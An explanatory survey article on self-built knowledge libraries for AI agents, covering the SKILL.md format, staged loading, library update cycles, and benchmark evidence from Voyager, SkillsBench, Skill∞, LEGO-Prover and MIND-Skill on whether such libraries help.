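# Knowledge libraries that AI agents build for themselves: benefits, drift and verification

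## What an agent's knowledge library is

An agent's knowledge library is a store of procedures, lessons and code that an AI agent consults when it starts a new task. The library is separate from the agent's language model, and its contents can change between tasks. For example, the agent can add what it worked out on its last task, or someone can correct an earlier entry. Researchers and companies build these libraries because a language model, once trained, does not learn from the work it does.

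An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps through tools, together with the software that runs it. That software is the *harness*. It gives the model its tools, puts text in front of it and carries out the actions it asks for. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write the resulting loop as

$$o_t \rightarrow r_t \rightarrow a_t \rightarrow o_{t+1}$$

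where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $r_t$ is its reasoning and $a_t$ is the action it takes, which leads to the next observation. For an agent in a web browser, the observation might be the text of a page and the action a click on a button. The loop runs until the agent finishes the task or uses up its budget of steps. The full record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and outcome, is a *trajectory*.

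The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, do not change throughout this process. What the agent learns exists only as text in the *context window*, the stretch of text the model can read at one time, and the next task starts with a fresh window. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has tracked down the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new. Pasting every old trajectory into the window would not solve this for long, because most of that text is irrelevant to the current task. Shivam, in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, reports that a Microsoft research project started from the difficulty that agents have more trouble finding what matters as the record of past interactions grows.

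Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that reconciles supplier invoices, one per task. The agent opens the invoice in a web portal, exports its lines, and compares them with the purchase order in the wholesaler's accounts. It then either marks the invoice as matched or passes it to a clerk, as company rules require for any difference above €5. One day the agent gets an invoice with 130 lines, and the totals differ by thousands of euros. After some thirty steps it discovers that the portal's export button delivers only the rows on screen, fifty at a time, so eighty lines are missing. It exports the other two pages and the totals agree. The next morning another long invoice arrives. The agent has the same weights and an empty context window, so it has to discover the export problem again. If it fails, a clerk spends an hour on an invoice that had nothing wrong with it.

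### What an entry looks like

An *entry* is one item in the library. Much of the literature uses "skill" for an entry that sets out how to do something, though Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, found the word attached to at least six different kinds of thing. The invoice agent could record its discovery in several forms. It could write a function in code, which the harness can run:

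```python
def export_all_lines(portal, invoice_id):
    """Return every line of an invoice, page by page."""
    lines, page = [], 1
    while len(lines) < portal.line_count(invoice_id):
        lines += portal.export(invoice_id, page)
        page += 1
    return lines
```

Or it could write a lesson, a few sentences of advice that the harness puts into the context window when they seem relevant:

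> The portal's export button exports only the rows on screen, at most fifty. Before comparing totals, check that the number of exported lines matches the line count at the top of the invoice.

A workflow covers the whole job as a sequence of steps:

> 1. Open the invoice and note its line count.
> 2. Export every page and check the count.
> 3. Fetch the purchase order and compare line by line.
> 4. If the difference is €5 or less, mark the invoice as matched. Otherwise pass it to the clerk.

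The SKILL.md package can hold all of these together. It is a folder with one required file, `SKILL.md`, which opens with a name and a description and continues with instructions in ordinary text. Scripts and reference documents can sit beside it. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public standard for the format, allows 64 characters for the name and 1,024 for the description. The start of such a file might look like this:

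```
---
name: reconcile-invoice
description: Checks a supplier invoice in the web portal
  against its purchase order. Use when a task gives an
  invoice number.
---
Run scripts/export_all_lines.py to get the invoice lines.
For suppliers that bill freight separately, read
references/suppliers.md before comparing totals.
```

An entry's form limits what anyone can do with it later. The table follows Li's comparison, and its last row covers knowledge trained into a model's weights.

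| Form | Can a machine run it? | Can a person read and edit it? | How can one test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code function | Yes | Yes | Run it against tests |
| Written lesson | No | Yes | Indirectly, by whether tasks go better with it |
| SKILL.md package | Where it contains code | Yes | Tests for the code; a judge or task results for the text |
| Trained weights | Only through a compatible model | No | Probe the model's behaviour |

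A workflow in plain text belongs with the lessons in this respect, and one that software executes step by step belongs with the code.

Instead of keeping a library, the wholesaler could collect a few thousand trajectories and train the model on them, which would put the fifty-row limit somewhere in the weights. Zhou and colleagues describe knowledge of that kind as static and opaque. If the portal's operator raised the limit to a hundred rows, someone could correct the lesson above by changing one word. Correcting the weights would take another round of training, because nobody can find and edit the numbers that encode "fifty", and nobody could confirm the change by reading the result. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* also points out that people can share such files with their team and track versions with Git, the program software developers use to record changes to their code.

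It helps to be exact about what separates a skill from the other things an agent uses. Jiang and colleagues define one as a tuple of four parts,

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R)$$

where $C$ is the condition under which the skill applies, $\pi$ is the procedure itself, $T$ is the condition under which it has finished, and $R$ is the interface: a name, the inputs and what comes back. For the invoice skill, $C$ holds when the task gives an invoice number, and $T$ holds once the invoice is either matched or with the clerk. A plan lacks the permanence, since an agent draws it up for one task and drops it. A memory in the usual sense records what happened, where a skill records how to act. A tool such as a web search performs one operation and leaves the order of operations to the agent. Li draws the line between tools and skills by history. The same Python function is a tool if a developer supplies it ready-made,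 and a skill if the agent proposed it, revised it after failures and will go on maintaining it.

### Loading in stages

Text in the context window costs money on every call to the model, whether or not the task needs it. Agents that use SKILL.md packages therefore load them in stages, a technique known as progressive disclosure. *Developer's Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills* (Nigam and Saboo, 2026) gives figures for Google's Agent Development Kit in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. At startup, the harness loads the name and description of every skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill. When the agent judges that a skill fits the task, it loads the full instructions, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. It opens reference files only if the instructions call for them. An agent with ten skills starts each call with about 1,000 tokens of descriptions, compared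 with 10,000 for a single prompt that contains everything.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how an agent uses a skill for handling PDF files. When a user asks for something involving a PDF form, the context window already contains the names and descriptions of all installed skills. The model sees that one of them concerns PDFs and reads that skill's `SKILL.md`. That file refers to a second document, `forms.md`, which explains how to fill in forms, and the model reads that too before it starts work. The skill's folder also contains a Python script that lists the fields of a form. The agent can run the script without loading it or the PDF into the context window.

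The agent decides whether to open an entry from its description alone, and the specification's example of a poor description, "Helps with PDFs", gives it very little information. The first stage also uses more tokens as the library grows. At 100 tokens each, a thousand skills take up 100,000 tokens before the task begins, so a large library needs a search step to narrow the choice first.

### How a library changes

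Write $L_t$ for the library at time $t$: the entries it then contains, plus records about them, such as how often the agent has used each one. An update is the step from $L_t$ to $L_{t+1}$. In slightly simplified form, Li's notation for it is

$$L_{t+1} = \text{Apply}(u_t, L_t)$$

where $u_t$ is a list of edits. A trigger sets off the update, for instance the end of a task, a failure or a weekly timer. A signal, such as the task's score or a written critique, determines which edits to make. If no trigger ever leads to an edit, then $L_{t+1} = L_t$ and the library is static.

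Li distinguishes ten kinds of edit to a library, though almost no system supports all of them. *Add* puts in a new entry, and *prune* removes one or sets it aside. *Refine* changes an entry's content but not its interface, while *rewrite* may change both. *Merge* combines entries, *split* divides one, and *compose* chains several into a longer procedure. *Distill* compresses trajectories into an entry, and *abstract* turns a procedure for one case into a template for many. *Rerank* changes only how a search ranks entries.

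The time index matters because an agent with library $L_{60}$ may act quite differently from the same agent with $L_{40}$, even though its weights are the same. A pass rate measured at $t = 40$ therefore may not hold twenty updates later.

The cycle begins with a trajectory. The invoice agent finishes its 130-line invoice, the harness keeps the record, and a model drafts `export_all_lines` from it as a candidate entry. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an early working version of the whole cycle for the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft tools from them. Their agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a program for each task, such as `craftStoneShovel()`, and each program was a candidate entry.

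The next step is a test. Voyager's harness ran the program in the game and sent GPT-4 any error messages and game feedback, such as a note that the recipe needed two more planks. GPT-4 then revised the program. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested what to change. After four rounds without success, the agent moved on to another task. Only programs that passed this check entered the library. The decision to let an entry in is called *admission*, and Li considers it the most important boundary in the cycle because models easily produce plausible candidates. Plausible candidates can also do harm. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which curated skills raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. A simple test of the invoice function would be to run it on a few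 old invoices and compare the number of lines with the clerk's records.

Voyager then stored each admitted program under an *embedding* of its description, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each new task, a smaller model, GPT-3.5, drafted a suggestion for solving it. In a step called *retrieval*, the harness combined this suggestion with feedback from the game and searched for the five programs with the most similar descriptions. It then added them to GPT-4's prompt so that GPT-4 could build on them when writing the new program.

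The last part of the cycle is upkeep, because entries go out of date. If the portal's operator renames the export button, `export_all_lines` may stop working. In Li's example of a maintenance pass, a system clarifies an ambiguous step in one entry, merges two that duplicate each other and quarantines a third that has been of little use. Each change goes through the admission test again. If a change fails, the old version stays or the candidate waits for review. Li's account of the cycle has eight stages. Besides those above, it includes moving knowledge from the library into weights or to other agents, and keeping records that let someone trace and undo a change. Real systems do not always follow the stages in order.

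### Where the idea came from

Libraries that a program builds for itself are older than language-model agents. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that writes programs from examples of what they should do. The system alternated between solving tasks and "sleep" phases, and in one of these phases it turned fragments that its solutions shared into library functions. With its learned library it could sort a list of numbers in five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the language it started with, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years. Voyager brought the idea to a language-model agent in 2023. Anthropic launched Agent Skills on 16 October 2025, chiefly as a way for people to write down their own procedures. It published the format as an open standard on 18 December, saying it hoped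 agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills themselves. Products that do some of this arrived within months. Nous Research, an American laboratory, released Hermes Agent in February 2026. According to Journal du Net's *Hermes Agent, l'agent IA qui apprend tout seul et ringardise OpenClaw*, the agent writes a skill after any task that took five or more tool calls and updates it when a later task calls for something different. Every seven days a background process removes unused skills, and it can merge those that are too similar. Google's kit supports a "skill factory", a skill whose instructions explain how to write other skills, although Nigam and Saboo recommend that a person review whatever it produces. Shivam reports that Microsoft is adding "procedural memory" to its Foundry Agent Service, which analyses what agents have done and turns the successful patterns into procedures.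 Research has also grown quickly. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, two date from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

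## Whether a library helps on new tasks

A library is worth keeping only if it helps with work the agent has not done yet. The wholesaler will never need to reconcile that 130-line invoice again. The next job might be another long invoice in the same portal, an invoice in another supplier's portal, or a different task, such as chasing a refund. Researchers have decent evidence that entries help when the same job comes with new data. They have little evidence on whether entries help with different jobs, and some of it is negative.

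### Why reuse could help

Suppose an agent has ten basic operations, such as opening a page, clicking a button or reading a file, and a task takes six of them in the right order. The number of possible six-step sequences is

$$10^6 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

and only one of them is right. Now give the agent five good entries, each of which bundles several operations into one call, so that the same task takes three steps. At each step there are fifteen options, ten operations and five entries, and the count drops to

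$$15^3 = 3{,}375$$

which is about 300 times smaller. The entries came from old tasks, but they shorten the search on any new task whose solution contains the same pieces.

If the new task contains none of those pieces, its solution still takes six steps, and the agent now has fifteen options at each. That makes $15^6$, or about 11.4 million sequences, so the library has made the search eleven times longer. Useless entries do harm even when the good ones fit. Put 95 of them on top of the five good ones, and the three-step solution is one of

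$$110^3 = 1{,}331{,}000$$

sequences, more than the agent faced with no library at all. With these numbers the break-even point is a library of 90 entries, since $(10+90)^3$ is a million again. If the good entries shortened the task only to four steps, the agent could afford no more than 21.

This arithmetic models exhaustive search. A language model instead writes whatever next step seems likely, so ninety-five irrelevant functions in files it never opens hardly affect it. Irrelevant entries can hurt it when retrieval is poor. If the harness picks the right five entries out of the hundred, the agent is back to fifteen options. If it picks five wrong ones, they take up room in the context window and may lead the model to follow a procedure that does not fit the task.

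Shorter solutions also give a language model fewer chances to make a mistake. If each step goes right 95% of the time, six steps succeed with probability $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$, and three steps with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. This advantage holds only if the library entries are at least as reliable as the basic operations, and a faulty entry causes the same mistake in every task that uses it.

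### Early gains in Minecraft and on the web

The Voyager experiments of 2023 gave the idea its first real support with a language model. Wang and colleagues ran their Minecraft agent with and without its library of programs. The version without the library levelled off late in a run, while the full agent kept making new kinds of item. The full agent also needed fewer rounds of prompting on new tasks in a new world. Minecraft suits a library unusually well because its tools build on one another. A player needs a stone pickaxe to mine the iron for an iron pickaxe, which is then needed to mine diamonds. The test was small and used GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

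In 2025, two projects applied the approach to web browsing. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues described Agent Skill Induction in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, and Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues described a similar system in *SkillWeaver*. In both, the agent turns what it has done on a website into small programs it can call later. Both teams reported that the same agent succeeded more often with these programs than without them. The new tasks were largely new requests on websites where the agent had already worked, which for the wholesaler would be like the next invoice in a familiar portal.

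### Skill∞ and the tasks it practised on

Several tests with newer models use the same benchmark, *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It contains 87 tasks from professional work, such as detecting invoice fraud, scheduling exams and formatting slides. Each task comes with a script that checks the result and a few skills that people have curated for that class of task. An agent can therefore attempt the same task with no skills, with the curated skills, or with skills from any other source.

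The most favourable recent result on SkillsBench for automatically written skills comes from *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which used two agents built on the same model. A task agent attempts the task with the current version of a skill installed. A meta agent then reads the trajectories, works out why attempts failed and writes revised versions of the skill, at most four per task. A separate reviewer rejects versions that change nothing of substance or that the task agent never opens. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model, the resulting skills reached a pass rate of 60.7% on 83 tasks, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated skills and 45.5% with no skills.

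Each task had five trials, 415 in all, so the rates correspond to 252, 234 and 189 passes. The lead of 63 passes over the agent without skills is large. The lead of 18 over human-curated skills is small, though it persisted when Tao and colleagues changed the model (66.5% against 61.2%) and the harness (56.9% against 53.3%). The gain over having no skills varied widely by field. In mathematics the pass rate rose from 36% to 92%, but on only five tasks. In cybersecurity it stayed at 51.4%, and in finance it fell slightly, from 28.9% to 26.7%.

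The skills were optimised on close relatives of the tasks that produced these scores. Tao and colleagues took their practice tasks from *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presented an earlier optimiser and generated a training variant of each SkillsBench task for it. A variant has different filenames and data, and sometimes a different sub-domain, so a skill that had memorised an answer from practice would fail. But it is still the same kind of job, because the format of the tests and the expected shape of the output stay the same. The invoice agent would be practising on March invoices from one portal and being tested on April invoices from the same portal.

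Each task also got its own skill, so the 60.7% does not measure the benefit of a shared library, where an entry from one task might help with another. In terms of the search example, each agent was given the few good entries and did not have to sort them from the 95 useless ones. Zhang and colleagues say they do not address how to organise or maintain a collection of such skills.

The comparison with human-curated skills is also uneven. Tao and colleagues instruct the meta agent to read the test code of the practice tasks and, where needed, their reference solutions. This is legitimate because those are training materials, but the real tasks have tests of the same format, so a skill can carry over knowledge of what the tests check. In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files, and without guidance it failed every trial. The meta agent compared a failed attempt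 with the reference solution, found that the agent had assigned some parts to the wrong group and misplaced others, and wrote a script that groups and places them correctly. The next version passed all five test trials. Li and colleagues, by contrast, do not allow the human-curated skills to refer to specific tests or expected outputs.

Part of the score comes from a further stage in which the meta agent revised its own instructions. Without this stage, the pass rate was 55.9%, about the same as with the human-curated skills. The practice material for this stage included a 3D scene task that appears to be the one just described, so at least part of this tuning also used material close to the benchmark.

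Zhang and colleagues describe a skill that failed when the job shifted a little further. In a form-filling task, the practice variant was a medical intake form and the test was a form for California's small claims court. The skill included a rule to fill in only the fields mentioned in the case description and leave the others empty. This is right for the medical form, but the court form has boxes that must be ticked "no" when the description doesn't mention the subject. The agent passed four out of four attempts without the skill and none out of five with it. Most of the skill transferred well, and 43 of the 47 individual checks still passed, but the one rule that held only for medical forms made the agent fail the task each time. A second round of practice made things worse, because it used the medical form again and the optimiser stated the rule more firmly.

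On three problems from another benchmark, KernelBench, the agent had to make code for graphics processors run faster. One skill from Skill∞ served all three, which makes it closer to a shared entry, and the mean speed-up rose from 1.02 without a skill to 1.62 with it. However, Tao and colleagues scored the skill on the same three problems they had optimised it for, so the result doesn't show whether it would help on a new one.

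### Skills that people curate and skills that agents write cold

The SkillsBench results partly support the case for libraries and partly count against it. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the mean pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The agents had not written these skills, and the skills were not allowed to contain filenames, values or command sequences from the tasks. So a good entry can help an agent with a task that the entry does not spell out.

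The 16.6-point gain is probably larger than an ordinary user would see. Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that become significantly easier with skills, and rejected those that agents could solve without guidance. They also chose high-quality skills, which average 10.1 on their twelve-point scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills. Skills also lengthen the prompt, so some of the gain could come from giving the agent more relevant text, whatever its form. Li and colleagues list this as an open problem and propose testing it by giving the agent other text of the same length.

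Even these skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared trajectories with and without the skill and found a few recurring causes. Some skills prescribed a heavier procedure than the task needed, or replaced a better approach that the agent would have taken by default. Others directed the agent to software it could not debug. Long skills written as comprehensive documentation helped least, adding 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for skills of compact or standard length. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. That fits the worry about crowded libraries, but these were different tasks, and those with many skills may differ in other ways.

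The benefit disappeared when the agent wrote the skills itself. In the current version of SkillsBench, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points on the three combinations Li and colleagues tested. The first version, from February 2026, reported an average loss of 1.3 points, the figure Jiang and colleagues cite. Other measured effects were also close to zero. Tao and colleagues found a drop from 45.5% to 42.9% with GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points in the first version of SkillsBench.

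The set-up changed between the two versions, which may explain some of the larger loss. In the first version, the agent wrote down relevant procedures and then solved the task. In the second, one session reads the task's instructions and writes the skills, and a new session has to find and use them without access to the earlier session's reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss combines the effects of the skills' quality, the solver's difficulty in finding them, and interference between the two sessions. On one harness, for example, both sessions share a file system, so files left by the first can reach the second.

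When the agent wrote its skills, it had seen the task, but Li and colleagues had told it not to solve it, and it had no trajectories, failed attempts or feedback to learn from. This setup tests whether a model can write useful procedures from what it already knows, and it seems that it mostly cannot. The invoice agent could not have written its lesson this way, because its training data would not contain the fifty-row limit of one supplier's portal. The SkillsBench figures for self-written skills therefore do not measure the value of a library learned from experience.

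Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that experience makes the difference. On the same 83 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 29.9% with no skill and 43.6% with human-curated skills. After one round, in which the optimiser wrote a skill from four practice attempts, the rate was 48.2%. In a second round, fresh agents used that skill and the optimiser repaired what had gone wrong, which raised the rate to 56.9%. With GPT-6 Luna, Tao and colleagues measured SkillEvolver at 54.5%, which was still better than no skill but just below the human-curated skills.

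### A library whose lemmas served once

The skills discussed so far only had to work again on the tasks they came from. LEGO-Prover had a more ambitious aim, as it was meant to build a growing library of mathematical results for use on later problems. The system turns proofs in ordinary English into formal proofs that a program called Isabelle can check. One set of processes, the prover, works on the problems, while another, the evolver, proves small supporting results called lemmas, tries to make them more general and adds them to the library. When the prover starts a problem, it retrieves lemmas that look relevant. The system's developers reported that it beat Draft-Sketch-Prove, an earlier method that simply prompts the model for a formal proof, and they credited the library.

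Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, checked whether the library was responsible, first by counting how often proofs reused lemmas. Three runs of gpt-4o-mini over the full test set produced 189 successful proofs, for which the prover had received 583 different lemmas. Thirteen of the proofs contained a retrieved lemma word for word, so the model was able to use retrieved lemmas, but no lemma appeared verbatim in more than one proof. One lemma's name did recur, but in a faulty step that the software then replaced. Runs with two stronger models, gpt-4o and o3-mini, produced another 84 proofs, again with no reuse.

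LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many lemmas serve as examples to adapt, and a count of verbatim reuse would miss adapted lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore measured how much of a lemma had to be deleted or replaced before it matched part of a proof. They compared retrieved lemmas with others from the same library that the prover had not been given. The retrieved lemmas matched single proofs more closely, which suggests borrowing, but the difference disappeared when the researchers looked for lemmas that matched two or more proofs. This was partly because, for some problems, the retriever fetched no lemma that it also fetched for another problem, so reuse was impossible whatever the library contained.

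Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute LEGO-Prover's better scores to extra computation rather than to its library. The original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts per problem, but it didn't count the evolver's work, and a LEGO-Prover attempt uses more computation even without the evolver. Based on price, they estimate that one LEGO-Prover attempt takes about six times as much computation as a baseline attempt, and fourteen times as much with o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with equal attempts and then with LEGO-Prover limited to the baseline's budget.

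| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| gpt-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| gpt-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

A library may need time to grow before it helps, so a short run could underestimate its value. To allow for this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also let the baseline run longer, until it had cost about as much as the full LEGO-Prover runs. With gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, the baseline stayed level with LEGO-Prover or ahead of it throughout. With o3-mini, the researchers ran out of money before the budgets matched.

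The study has several limitations. The 189 proofs, its largest set, come from gpt-4o-mini, the model with which LEGO-Prover performed worst, trailing the baseline even at equal attempts. The 10% samples contain only about two dozen problems, so one extra proof raises the score by four points. In the runs with gpt-4o and o3-mini, the released code also loaded all the test problems into the evolver at the start, and it is unclear how this affected the results. The models date from 2024 and January 2025, and a stronger one might write more general lemmas. Competition problems may also be poorly suited to a library, since they have less in common than one wholesaler's invoices.

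In an earlier paper, *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found hardly any direct reuse in LEGO-Prover or in TroVE, a system that builds a toolbox of Python functions. TroVE also did no better than versions of itself without a library, in a comparison that, they note, happened to use equal computation. They also mention DynaSaur, an agent that writes its own functions, whose developers reported record scores on a benchmark for general assistants but little reuse of the functions. Extra computation would explain how it scored so well with so little reuse. As of 2025, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues knew of no other work on such libraries that had controlled for computation.

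These findings don't contradict the Skill∞ result, because a LEGO-Prover lemma could be reused only if it fitted a second problem, while a Skill∞ skill was by design used again on the job it was made for. But Tao and colleagues did not control for computation either. Optimising one skill took 8.7 million input tokens on average, and the agent without a skill got no extra attempts to make up for this.

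### What a fair test needs

A test of whether a library helps on new tasks has to use tasks that played no part in writing or choosing the entries. How to set them aside depends on what "new" means. If the wholesaler splits its invoices at random, every supplier will appear on both sides of the split, and the test will measure how well the library handles familiar portals. To find out whether the library helps with new suppliers, the wholesaler has to hold back every invoice from some suppliers. It should also freeze the library during the test or, if the library must keep changing, score each task before the agent learns from it.

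The same agent then attempts the same tasks with no library. This baseline needs to be measured again whenever the model changes. On the 83 SkillsBench tasks, the pass rate without skills was 29.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.5% for GPT-6 Luna, each in its own harness. Human-curated skills raised those rates by 13.7 and 10.9 points, respectively. A library that clearly helped last year may add little to a newer model that can do the tasks without it.

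Comparing the runs with and without the library task by task is useful because the totals can hide tasks that the library made worse. If an agent handles 60 of 100 held-back invoices correctly without the library and 70 with it, the library may have fixed ten and broken none, or it may have fixed 16 and broken six. In the second case, if the library made no real difference and each of the 22 changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still occur about one time in twenty. The six broken invoices are worth reading in any case.

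Equal computation is harder to arrange, because a library costs money before it saves any. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did it in both directions, by cutting the library system's attempts and by extending the baseline's. For a library in daily use one can also work out when it pays for itself. If building it costs $C$, and a task costs $c_0$ without it and $c_L$ with it, the saving covers the cost after

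$$n = \frac{C}{c_0 - c_L}$$

tasks, provided that $c_L$ is the smaller. Zhang and colleagues measured about 424,000 tokens per run without a skill and 342,000 with one, though on different variants of the tasks. Tao and colleagues found that SkillEvolver consumed about 8.1 million input tokens per skill with their model. Taken together, and very roughly, since the models differ and most of the input tokens were cheaper cached ones, that comes to about a hundred runs. A skill that also raises the pass rate may be worth its cost much sooner. One for a job that comes up twice a year has to justify itself by that improvement alone.

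Another comparison gives the agent raw trajectories instead of the library. The harness finds the most similar past task and puts its unedited record in the context window. If this works as well as the library, the benefit comes from access to records of past tasks, and distilling them into lessons or functions only shortens the text. Raw trajectories have matched distilled lessons in some experiments.

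Finally, evaluators have to count how often the agent uses each entry, and on how many different tasks. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues call a lemma reused $n$ times if it appears in $n+1$ proofs, so the first use doesn't count as reuse. An entry's presence in the prompt does not show that the agent used it. In the first version of SkillsBench, Li and colleagues saw OpenAI's Codex harness acknowledge a skill and then often solve the task in its own way. Zhang and colleagues had a skill for planning household actions. Its instructions were correct, but agents did not open it, and every trial failed. When the researchers rewrote only the skill's description, agents opened it in all five trials and passed each time. The new description names the SkillsBench task, so it is unlikely to help agents find the skill for other tasks.

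## Turning past work into reusable entries

After a few months the invoice agent has hundreds of trajectories, and most of their content is useless for the next job. There are two main ways to find the parts worth keeping. The first is to look for code that recurs in several solutions and make it a library function if naming it shortens the whole collection. This method is exact but works only on programs. The second is to have a language model read the trajectories and write down the lesson. A model can summarise any trajectory, but much of the difficulty is in deciding how general the lesson should be.

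### Compression

Suppose the agent writes a script for each job, and several scripts contain the same 12-token loop for exporting page after page. A library definition of the loop takes 14 tokens, twelve for the loop and two for its name. Each script can then replace the loop with a 3-token call. If $k$ scripts use it, the collection shrinks by

$$12k - (14 + 3k) = 9k - 14$$

tokens. With one use the result is −5, so naming the loop makes the collection longer. Two uses save 4 tokens and four save 22. By this criterion a piece that occurs only once never enters the library, which would have kept out the LEGO-Prover lemmas that served a single proof.

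DreamCoder, the program-writing system from 2020, uses the same criterion but measures length by probability. Ellis and colleagues look for the library $L$ that minimises

$$-\log P[L] \;+\; \sum_{x} \min_{\rho} \big(-\log P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid L]\big)$$

The first term is the length of the library. The sum runs over all tasks $x$, and for each task, $\rho$ ranges over ways of writing the solution the system found. $P[\rho \mid L]$ is the probability of the program $\rho$ given the library. A program that needs few calls has a high probability and so a short description. For tasks specified by example inputs and outputs, $P[x \mid \rho]$ is 1 if the program solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, so only working solutions count.

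The minimum is taken over ways of writing a solution because shared structure is often hidden. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from each may have no useful fragment in common until both are rewritten as "apply this operation to every item". DreamCoder found this function, which programmers call `map`, from a small set of primitives. That case had about $10^{14}$ possible rewrites. Ellis and colleagues limited how many evaluation steps could separate a program from its rewrite, and stored the rewrites in a structure that keeps shared parts only once. The structure had about a million nodes and took minutes to compute, whereas listing the rewrites one by one would have taken centuries. The system built a library of around twenty operations from 109 list-processing tasks.

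The method still struggles with long programs. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present a faster one called Stitch, which skips the rewriting. It starts with a function that is nothing but a hole, fills the hole in piece by piece, and checks at each stage where the unfinished function fits the existing programs. Here is their example in ordinary notation, without the loop around the second program:

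```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
3 + 4 * (3 + x)
2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
```

The unfinished function $3 + \square$ fits in four places: the first line, the second line, the `3 + x` inside the second, and the outer bracket in the third. Filling the hole with a product gives $3 + \alpha \times \beta$, which fits in three of them. Adding detail can only remove matches, and no function can save more at a place than the size of the code there. So the sizes of the matching pieces add up to a ceiling on what any function built from $3 + \square$ can save. Not counting brackets, three of the pieces have seven symbols and one has three, so the ceiling is 24. For $2 + \square$, which fits only `2 + 4` and `2 + 1`, the ceiling is 6. Once Stitch has a finished function that saves more than a branch's ceiling, it can drop that branch without losing the best function, which in this example is $3 + \alpha \times \beta$.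 Stitch then rewrites the programs with the new function and starts again, so later functions can call earlier ones.

Bowers and colleagues found that Stitch ran a thousand to ten thousand times as fast as DreamCoder's algorithm, used about a hundredth of the memory, and produced libraries of similar quality. Stitch processed collections of a few hundred programs in minutes or less, while DreamCoder's algorithm could not process even the simplest of these collections. However, Stitch compares programs as written, so it can miss shared structure that appears only after the programs are rewritten. The two methods can work together.

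The number of tokens an entry saves doesn't show how useful it is. Storing the login code at the top of every script saves many tokens, but any competent model can write that code without help. Storing the fifty-row limit, which came up in one trajectory, is a net loss of 5 tokens by the count above, but overlooking it there would have wasted an hour of a clerk's time.

### Distilling a success

Agents that work by writing text and clicking produce little code to compress, so most current systems have a language model write the entries. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual pipeline, which selects the trajectories worth learning from, abstracts them into lessons or procedures, organises the results and packages them. None of these steps guarantees that the summary keeps what made the original attempt work.

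*MIND-Skill* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) checks the summary by having a second agent work from it. For the 130-line invoice, an *induction agent* would read the task and the successful trajectory and write a skill. Its first draft might say to export the lines and compare them with the purchase order. A *deduction agent* would then attempt the job in the live portal, using the task and the skill but not the trajectory. It would export only fifty lines, find that the totals disagree and send the invoice to the clerk.

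This attempt produces three kinds of feedback. The task's tests show that it failed. A judge, another language model, compares the two trajectories and finds that the original went on to a second and third page. It checks whether both follow the same procedure, ignoring differences in variable names or step counts. The judge also checks the skill itself for completeness and for details copied from the original case. Another model then identifies what was missing from the induction agent's instructions, a third revises them, and the induction agent writes the skill again. After up to eight rounds, the system keeps the best version, ranked first by the tests, then by agreement with the original trajectory, then by the quality of the document.

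Adding "export three pages" to the skill would pass the test but be wrong for the next invoice. To prevent such fixes, the diagnosing model is not shown the original trajectory and is prompted to reject them. If the deduction agent guessed the name of a data field wrongly, for instance, the fix should be an instruction to look the name up.

The main test was AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores across nine simulated apps. Li and colleagues wrote one skill for each of 90 training tasks and tested on 585 others, giving the agent three skills per task. With Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B as the model, the pass rates were:

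| Skills given to the agent | Normal tasks (168) | Challenge tasks (417) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 36.7% |
| Written in a single pass | 63.7% | 45.1% |
| MIND-Skill, full loop | 71.4% | 51.8% |
| Full loop, no comparison of trajectories | 66.1% | 45.8% |
| Full loop, no review of the document | 64.3% | 46.5% |
| Full loop, no task tests | 68.5% | 48.0% |

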